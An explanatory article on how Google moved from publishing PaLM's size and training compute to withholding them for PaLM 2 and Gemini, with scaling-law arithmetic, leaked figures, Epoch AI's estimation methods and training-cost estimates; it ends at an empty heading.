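# Google's move from publishing to withholding the size and training compute of its language models, from PaLM to Gemini

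## What model size and training compute mean, and what Google published about PaLM in 2022

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People commonly describe a model's scale by its size, which is the number of parameters it contains, and its training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train it. When Google announced PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, in April 2022, it published enough for outsiders to know both. Google withheld both figures for the main models in its 2023 reports on PaLM's successors, PaLM 2 and Gemini.

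A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. Developers measure training text in tokens, each of which is a word or piece of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The training software compares that prediction with the actual token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the process takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

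### The arithmetic of a training run

For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Most parameters are weights, numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. As a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per parameter. The backward pass, in which the software works out how the error would change if each parameter changed, takes about twice as many operations. According to the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, this is because each layer needs two such calculations, one for its weights and one for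 its inputs. The two passes together therefore take about six operations per parameter for each token.

The formula leaves out the computation that compares each token with the others in the same passage. Kaplan and colleagues drop that term because it is small when the network's internal width is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length. For PaLM's passages of 2,048 tokens, a twelfth is about 170. Gopher, a model roughly half PaLM's size, had a width of 16,384, so the omission matters little at this scale.

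PaLM had 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. The sum is therefore:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Any reader could do this calculation in 2022 from two published numbers, and Google's own researchers used the same result. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) listed PaLM at 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, October 2022) put it at about 2,500 zettaFLOP, the same quantity in another unit. Both papers came largely from inside Google, so they are not independent checks, but they show that the company's staff treated the figure as ordinary public information.

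### What Google disclosed about PaLM

Two Google software engineers, Narang and Chowdhery (2022), announced PaLM in a blog post, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. They gave the parameter count, the type of network (a dense Transformer, the standard design for language models) and the hardware. They described the training data as web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and GitHub code, with 22% of the text in languages other than English and 5% of it code. They pointed readers to a full paper containing a datasheet, which documents the training data, and a model card, a short standard document on a model's inputs, training, evaluation and limits. Synced reported the token count within days in *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). A year later, in *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023),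 CNBC compared that count with the size of PaLM 2's training data, which Google was then unwilling to publish.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designs for neural networks and uses to train its models. Google joins TPUs into supercomputers called pods. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a v4 pod holds 4,096 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s. Google split PaLM's training across two pods and used more chips than any earlier training run on TPUs.

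Chips don't run at peak speed throughout a training run, because they have to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Narang and Chowdhery reported 57.8% for PaLM, which they called the highest yet for a language model of that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, suggests in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* assuming 30% for large language models whose developers do not report a figure.

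Google also published PaLM's training time and power draw. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy with a section on carbon emissions, quotes the PaLM paper's figures of 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps", at a measured 378.5 watts per chip. That comes to about 8.4 million chip-hours. Half of that is about 4.2 million, fairly close to Tay and colleagues' estimate of about 4.4 million chip-hours for half of PaLM's training budget.

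A reader could also use these numbers to estimate training compute from the hardware instead of the model. Multiplying 6,144 chips by 1,200 hours, peak speed and 57.8% utilisation gives about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds more than the formula gives, and adding the shorter period on 3,072 chips would widen the gap. Part of the difference arises because the multiplication treats downtime and repeated steps as productive work. Another part arises because the utilisation figure Google reported counts everything the chips compute, including intermediate results they recompute to save memory, whereas the formula counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires. The two methods agree on the order of magnitude, but an estimate based only on the hardware figures will probably be too high.

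### What the figures tell an outsider

Parameter count most directly affects the cost of running a model after training. The chips that serve the model must hold its parameters in memory. At one byte each, PaLM's parameters take up 540 gigabytes, which alone would fill the memory of at least 16 TPU v4 chips. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) describes Google running PaLM on 64 chips, where it could process a 64-token message, with 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation as context, and produce a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds. Each token of that reply takes roughly two operations per parameter, or about a trillion FLOP. A rival or customer who knows the size of a dense model can therefore make a reasonable estimate of what it costs to serve.

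Training compute is a better indicator than model size of what a model cost to build, because it largely determines how many chips the developer needs and for how long. It is also a rough guide to capability. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, fell smoothly as compute increased. Their fitted curve implies that ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%.

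Particular skills are harder to predict. Wei and colleagues looked at a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown one worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance. PaLM did better than chance, but only in its 540-billion-parameter version. The same paper shows that models trained with more compute are not always more capable. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both of those models were larger and had used more compute. Better data or design may explain the difference.

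Energy use also depends on the hardware. PaLM's chip-hours and power draw imply that training used about 3,200 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other data-centre overhead. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3. PaLM took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but only roughly two and a half times as much electricity, mostly because of newer chips and higher utilisation. Carbon emissions depend on location as well. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on an open model of 176 billion parameters, reports that training the model used more electricity than training Meta's OPT (433 megawatt-hours against 324) but emitted about a third as much carbon, because the local grid was cleaner. To estimate the environmental impact of training a model, outsiders need to know how much compute it took, which chips were used and where it was trained.

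### Compute-optimal scaling

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who makes the model larger must train it on less text. Compute-optimal scaling means choosing the model size and amount of training text that together produce the best model for that compute.

Early on, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into more parameters. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and for two years they trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens each, whatever the model's size.

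In March 2022, the month before the PaLM announcement, researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory with the same parent company as Google, overturned the advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways, one of which was to fit this equation to the final losses:

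loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. The best model for a given compute budget balances those two penalties, and all three analyses found that this required parameters and tokens to grow in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the 2020 study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for every model. This schedule sets how parameter adjustments shrink as training proceeds. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so modest amounts of text seemed less useful than they were.

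The team then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The team could afford only this one comparison at full scale, which they listed as a limitation of the study. The result still became the field's rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as about 20 training tokens per parameter.

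The table below applies the formula to five models. The sizes of the first three come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The size of Llama 3, a later model from Meta, comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the formula (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 |
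| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 63 |

By this standard, PaLM was far too large for its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens and around 14 times the compute that PaLM received. At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's training compute would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. Tay and colleagues acknowledged that PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters was "relatively low" and thought more text could still improve the model. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM still beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks, which is less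 surprising given that it had more than four times Chinchilla's compute.

Before 2022, parameter count was a reasonable proxy for training compute because nearly all developers trained on a similar amount of text. It became unreliable once they began to vary the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Many have since deliberately gone well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Chinchilla but took more than ten times the compute to train. It also took about two and a half times as much compute as PaLM, with an eighth of the parameters. For models like this, knowing the size without the token count gives an outsider some idea of the serving cost but very little idea of the scale of the training run.

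### Disclosure before PaLM

Google and DeepMind had been similarly open about earlier models. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a conversational model, reported that the model had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for about 57.7 days. For Gopher and Chinchilla, DeepMind published the number of layers, internal width, learning rate and batch size, along with the parameter and token counts.

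Google also published figures for GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the active parameters) for each token. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters in total, almost seven times as many as GPT-3. According to *GLaM* (2021), training it took 456 megawatt-hours, about a third of the estimate for GPT-3. For this type of model, the formula works only with the number of active parameters, not the total.

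The published figures sometimes conflicted. Hoffmann and colleagues list LaMDA's training text as 168 billion tokens and Wei and colleagues list 674 billion, a fourfold difference, though both papers had DeepMind authors. Because Google had published which chips it used and how long they ran, readers could check both counts. At the 56.5% utilisation that Epoch AI cites for LaMDA, the chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which falls between the totals the two token counts imply.

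Some people at Google wanted more disclosure. In April 2022, the month Google announced PaLM, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that machine-learning papers should state carbon emissions explicitly. Most of the team worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI research. They hoped that this would lead developers to compete "on more than just model quality".

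## What Google's later documents disclose, and the reasons it gave

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023, thirteen months after PaLM, and the same day published a technical report, a developer's own long account of a model that may omit what a research paper would include. In a passage quoted that day by Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, the report describes the largest model, PaLM 2-L, as "significantly smaller" than PaLM but trained with more compute. TechCrunch reported that Google gave no parameter counts, and that the only technical details it offered at the launch were the training software and the use of TPU v4 chips. Customers could choose among four versions, which CNBC listed from smallest to largest as Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn.

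A reader can still get something out of the two comparisons. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so PaLM 2-L lies below the first figure and above the second. In a blog post that CNBC quoted, Google also credited a "new technique" called compute-optimal scaling, which DeepMind had in fact published fourteen months earlier. If Google kept to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for a dense model becomes:

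training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

On that assumption, training compute above 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP implies more than about 145 billion parameters, and a size below 540 billion parameters implies less than about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The possible sizes span nearly a factor of four and the possible compute a factor of fourteen, and both ranges depend on a ratio Google did not publish.

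### Gemini 1.0

Gemini 1.0 followed in December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives parameter counts only for Nano, the smallest. Nano has two versions, one with 1.8 billion parameters for devices with less memory and one with 3.25 billion for devices with more. Google stored each parameter in four bits, so the two versions take up about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes. For Pro and Ultra, the overview table describes what each model is good for but gives no parameter count.

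Google wrote at much greater length about the hardware. It trained the Gemini models on TPU v4 and TPU v5e chips, using v4 for Ultra. The v4 chips were grouped in pods of 4,096 across more than one data centre. Google divided the model among the chips within each pod and divided the training data across pods. It kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares, and stored duplicate copies of the model's state in memory so that training could resume quickly after a failure. Google reported that these measures raised the "goodput" of its largest training job, meaning the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, from 85% to 97%.

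Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps. It differs from utilisation, so a run could have 97% goodput and 30% utilisation. Google published everything needed to estimate PaLM's training compute from its hardware. For Ultra, it did not publish the number of chips, the training time or the utilisation, and the chips' peak speed is public only through the separate TPU v4 paper.

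The remaining clues are weak. Google wrote of pods in the plural, so it must have used at least two, or about 8,000 chips, which is not many more than PaLM's 6,144. It described Ultra as a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2, so Ultra's training compute was presumably above PaLM 2's and therefore above PaLM's, but this sets no upper limit. Pre-training, the main stage of training, took "a matter of weeks" for Pro and used a fraction of Ultra's resources. Google gave no duration for Ultra, but it expected silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without any error message, to affect training "every week or two", which suggests that the run lasted more than a few weeks.

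Google did explain how it chose the amount of training data. It followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues for the largest models, and trained the smaller ones on significantly more tokens to improve their performance for a given amount of inference compute. Anyone who learned Ultra's training compute could therefore estimate its size fairly well from the formula above. Because compute grows with the square of size, a tenfold error in the compute would cause only about a threefold error in the parameter count. The estimate would be rougher than for PaLM 2, though, because Google trained Gemini on images, audio and video as well as text, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter was derived from models trained only on text.

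### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), released with the model in November, is eight pages long. It identifies Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts model but omits its total and active parameter counts, token count, and training compute.

Google stated that it had used TPUs but did not name the generation, so outsiders can no longer look up even the chips' peak speed. The rest of the passage, which is headed "Implementation and Sustainability", explains in general terms why TPUs suit this kind of work. Google wrote that the efficiency of its chips was "aligned with Google's commitment to operate sustainably", but gave no figure for energy or carbon. For PaLM, it had published the measured power draw of each chip.

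The card gives more detail on other subjects. Google DeepMind said it contained more essential information than earlier cards. It lists the sources of the training data fairly specifically: public datasets, web crawlers, commercial licences, users of Google products, Google's own workforce and other AI models. It also includes results from tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in one hard cybersecurity set, enough to trigger an internal alert threshold. On a newer and harder set, it solved none of 13 from start to finish.

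Google now issues these cards often. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists eighteen Gemini cards dated after Gemini 3 Pro's, up to early November 2026. Some are short because they refer to earlier ones for some details. For example, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a smaller model from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for hardware and software.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next flagship on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google opened it to the public on 13 October, and the index gives the same date for its model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied the model. The headings for the report's first ninety pages cover safeguards, misuse and loss of control, including findings on how far AI has automated Google's own AI research. "Model Training" has about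 a page, in the chapter on safety mitigations. None of these headings covers size or training compute, although the text below them could still include a figure.

### Gemma, the exception

Google does publish the sizes of its Gemma models, a separate family whose weights anyone can download. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, described Gemma 4 as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. The size is usually part of the name, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. jianyuh (2026), in *Gemma 4*, a set of reading notes on the model card, listed four versions:

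| Version | Total parameters | Effective or active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion |
| E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8–4 billion |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion |

The 26B version, like Gemini 3 Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its total parameter count is more than six times its active count, so using the total in the compute formula would overstate the compute by the same factor. A leaked size for Gemini 3 Pro would likewise be of little use unless it was clear whether the figure was the total or active count.

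Google has also disclosed details of Gemma's internal design. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that most Gemma 4 models have five layers that compare a token only with nearby tokens for every one that compares it with the whole passage. The Gemini 3 Pro model card has nothing at that level of detail.

Google has little choice about disclosing Gemma's size, because anyone who downloads the weights can count them. Gemini Nano is similar because Google designed it to run on customers' own devices, where a determined user could at least measure the file. Users of both models also need to know the size in advance, because the model has to fit in their device's memory. Customers use Gemini Pro and Ultra over the internet and never have a copy, so Google can withhold the sizes of those models.

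### The reasons Google gave

Google has said little in public about why it withholds these figures. In May 2023, CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI attributed the lack of disclosure to the competitive nature of the business. CNBC did not name anyone who had given this explanation, and a Google spokesperson declined to comment on the story. The preceding lines of the article are about Google's refusal to publish the size and details of its training data, so the explanation may not have covered parameter counts and compute.

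Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president at DeepMind, made a different argument at the press briefing before the PaLM 2 launch. According to TechCrunch, he said that larger models were not always better, and that parameter count was "not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models". He said people should judge a model by using it and seeing whether it helped them.

There is good evidence that a model's size can be a misleading guide to its ability. Besides the Chinchilla result, Google reported that PaLM 2 outperformed PaLM on a variety of tasks despite being smaller. A company launching a smaller model also has reason to worry that the press will assume a lower parameter count means a weaker product.

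None of this explains why Google withheld training compute, which Ghahramani did not address in the remarks TechCrunch quoted. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size, so publishing it would have answered much of the objection.

A parameter count is useful for judging a model's cost as well as its capability. In the blog post CNBC quoted, Google advertised PaLM 2 as having "fewer parameters to serve, and a lower serving cost". Since Google itself used the model's smaller size as a selling point, the actual count would have been useful to readers.

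OpenAI had set a precedent two months before PaLM 2. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. In the same report, it committed to independent auditing of its technology.

Like OpenAI, Google withheld model size and training compute, but it did not cite safety as a reason in any of the statements described here. It may have done so elsewhere, but OpenAI's reasons are not evidence of Google's.

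Google has used safety to justify caution over releasing its models, which is a separate matter from withholding their size. TechCrunch described this as the standard line from Google's representatives when they explained the company's slow and deliberate launches. The Gemini 4 Argon report includes a "Trusted Access" heading among its safety and security mitigations. Restricting who can use a model limits the harm people can do with it, but hiding its parameter count does not limit the harm that anyone who already has access can do.

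A safety argument for withholding size and compute would have to be that other developers could use these figures to estimate how much scale they need to match a model, so publishing them could help dangerous capabilities spread. This argument is reasonable, but a company protecting its commercial lead would want to withhold the same information. Even if Google did cite safety, outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

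### Tighter rules on publishing research

Google was also changing what its researchers could publish. In May 2023, The Washington Post first reported, in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, that Jeff Dean had told the research division at a quarterly meeting in February, three months before PaLM 2, to hold off sharing its work with the outside world. Ten months before the meeting, Dean had co-written the paper urging developers to publish their models' carbon emissions. The Post cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Dean told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

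Paper approval had already become stricter for language model researchers in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success led executives to declare a "Code Red". One former researcher told the Post that approval could take repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Some employees welcomed Dean's announcement, and one who attended said that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game". Others worried that rivals would publish their discoveries first, or that managers would use the approval process to bury controversial papers. Some researchers left over the restrictions.

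Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, explained the commercial logic in a blog post. He argued that publishing suits a company in peacetime because it helps the whole field grow, but that in wartime "it also matters how much your competitors' slice of the pie is growing".

Replying to the Post, Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that the company had set up an internal review process for AI in 2018, had carried out hundreds of reviews across its product areas, and still treated responsible AI as a top priority. The statement the Post printed did not mention research papers.

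In April 2025 the Financial Times reported further restrictions on publishing research at Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 from Google's two main AI laboratories. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries an extract from the story, which drew on accounts from seven current and former research scientists. They described tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing its 2017 Transformer paper now.

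A wish to get ahead does not fully explain some of the reported decisions. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, a summary of the same story, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, was more concerned about the loss to science. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubted that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules.

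The 2023 and 2025 rules, as the newspapers described them, cover whether and when Google publishes a research paper. They do not directly explain why a document about a finished product lacks particular numbers. Google published the PaLM 2 report on launch day, when the work was already a product and so met Dean's condition, and it published the Gemini 3 Pro card in the month of that model's release. The reason Dean reportedly gave does apply to such documents, because if rivals learn from what Google publishes, they learn less from a report without parameter counts, token counts or chip totals. Dean's remarks are second-hand, but they have a named speaker, while CNBC's line about "the companies" gives a motive without one.

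## Leaked figures and outside estimates

A week after the PaLM 2 launch, CNBC reported two of the numbers that Google had left out. According to internal documents that CNBC had seen, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google declined to comment. The formula for dense models, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives:

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

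That is 2.9 times PaLM's training compute, for a model 37% smaller, which fits Google's description of its largest PaLM 2 model.

The leaked figures fit less well with Google's claim to have used compute-optimal scaling. They imply about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM and 20 under the usual rule of thumb. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 250 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. Google may have found a different ratio in its own experiments, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the leak.

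CNBC did not publish the documents or say which of the four PaLM 2 versions the figures described, though the comparison with PaLM suggests they described the largest. At the launch, however, Google had confirmed CNBC's earlier report that it had trained PaLM 2 on 100 languages.

In the same article, CNBC reported from the documents that Google had trained LaMDA on 1.5 trillion tokens, a figure that is harder to accept. Training LaMDA's 137 billion parameters on that many tokens would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips and training time Google published for LaMDA allow only about half as much, even at peak speed. Google may have collected 1.5 trillion tokens and trained the model on only part of them, or the documents may have described a later version of LaMDA.

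If the PaLM 2 figure was also the size of a collection, the model's training compute could be below 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could not be below PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24, given Google's description. A 340-billion-parameter model would have to train on at least 1.2 trillion tokens to use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

No comparable leak exists for the main Gemini models, so outsiders have to estimate. The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, which chooses among three methods depending on what a developer has disclosed.

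Epoch AI estimates training compute by counting operations when a model's size and the amount of training text are public, as in the PaLM 2 calculation above. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch's database of models, prioritises this method because the alternative usually requires guessing hardware utilisation.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from chips, training time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the hardware estimate for PaLM. Epoch puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. If utilisation is the only unknown, Epoch can still grade the estimate "Confident", meaning there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3. The margin is a factor of 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", which typically applies when Epoch also has to work from plausible ranges for the hardware and training time.

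When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch can use benchmark imputation, which means estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. Scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases: slow at first, then steep, then flat as models approach full marks. In its simplest form, the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log C at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Epoch fits a curve for each benchmark to models whose compute is known, then solves it for the compute of the model in question:

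log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

It does this for every available benchmark and takes the median. The method is least precise near the top of the curve. Raising a score from 90% to 95% moves the estimate of log C almost four times as far as raising it from 50% to 55%, so a small difference in how two developers run a test can change the estimate a lot.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For the largest Llama 3 model, it gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. Five of the seven held-out estimates that Epoch lists were too high.

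Better data or a better design can raise a model's scores without extra compute, and imputing compute from those scores then gives an estimate that is too high. Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This works only if the model being estimated is about as efficient as the models used for the fit.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times the leaked estimate for PaLM 2, and labels the figure "low-precision". Epoch had neither a parameter count nor a token count, so it combined an estimate based on benchmark scores with one based on hardware.

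Google wrote only of "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips, in a passage that DatacenterDynamics quoted. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reportedly put the number at fourteen pods, or 57,344 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had gathered 77,000 TPU v4 chips for the Gemini effort. That effort included the smaller models too, so Google may have used fewer for Ultra.

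Assuming 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the lower chip count gives:

57,344 × 275 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 million ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Only the peak speed of 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s comes from Google. At 30% utilisation the estimate falls to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip count and training time affect the estimate more, as the table shows with utilisation held at 40%.

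| Chips | 30 days | 100 days | 120 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 77,000 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Others estimated about 8 × 10^25 FLOP from the same evidence by assuming a run of around four months and choosing a value between the results for the two chip counts. Epoch's hardware calculation is just as sensitive to the length of the run. It gave about 6 × 10^25, but an outside reader noticed that Epoch described a run of three to six months in its notes and allowed one to six in its code. Using three to six months would raise the estimate to about 10^26.

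Epoch's documentation does not list "low-precision" among its grades, so the label's exact meaning is unclear. If it allows a tenfold error, Ultra's training compute could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other evidence makes both ends unlikely. The low end is below the leaked estimate for PaLM 2, and Google called Ultra a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. The high end would have required Google to run 77,000 chips at 40% utilisation for nearly two years. A range of about 2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 is more plausible, and 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 are both well inside it.

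### Why compute does not reveal size

Even an exact figure for training compute would not give Ultra's parameter count. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies a dense model of about 650 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. The implied size falls to about 370 billion parameters if the true compute was a third of that figure, and rises to 1.1 trillion if it was three times as much.

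The estimate of Ultra's parameter count also depends on the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. At a fixed compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the ratio of 11 implied by the PaLM 2 leak would give about 890 billion parameters, while a ratio of 60 would give about 370 billion. A ratio near 20 is reasonable because Google followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, but it is still an assumption.

These sizes also apply only if Ultra is a dense model. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, its total size could be several times larger. Outsiders can therefore use the compute estimate to compare the scale of Ultra's training with PaLM's, but not to work out how much memory Ultra needs.

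### What it cost to train Ultra

Estimates of the cost of training Ultra differ more than estimates of its compute. The 2024 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, put the cost at $191 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put it at $30 million. Researchers at Epoch AI worked on both figures, which differ mostly because they measure different things.

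The AI Index figure is the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider. Cottier and colleagues instead estimated what the run cost a company that owned its hardware. They counted the value the chips lost during training, known as the amortised cost, and added electricity. Their formula for the hardware part is:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the assumed share of value that hardware loses each year because newer chips are better.

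Google does not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price. They estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that an equivalent chip would sell for about $12,100 on the open market, and took the geometric mean, about $5,200. Adding the rest of the server and the networking brings this to about $10,400 per chip. At their depreciation rate, hardware is worth 72% of its original price after one year and 52% after two.

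If Google used 57,344 chips for 100 days, as in the compute example, and the chips were two years old when training began, each would be worth about $5,500 and lose about 20 cents of value per hour. Over 138 million chip-hours, the lost value would total about $28 million before electricity, close to the published $30 million. The AI Index figure, divided by the same number of chip-hours, is about $1.39 per hour, nearly seven times the 20 cents calculated here.

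Part of that difference comes from the cloud provider's margin and from costs that the amortised figure leaves out, such as the data-centre building. Across all the models they studied, Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high as their own method did. The gap is wider for Ultra partly because they valued its TPUs at an estimated cost to Google, well below the price of comparable chips. At the open-market price of $12,100 per chip, the $28 million would become about $65 million, and the AI Index figure would be about three times that amount.

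The lower estimate is closer to what the run cost Google, because Google owned the chips. Cottier and colleagues give the lower estimate a 90% range of $6 million to $150 million for Ultra, based on their range of 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate for models trained on TPUs. The higher estimate better indicates what an outsider would have paid for the same run.

Neither figure is the cost of developing the model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and later tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They also estimate that research staff accounted for 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost, though they suspect this is too high. Google listed 941 contributors to Gemini, compared with OpenAI's 284 for GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each Gemini contributor had spent on the model.

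### Later Gemini models

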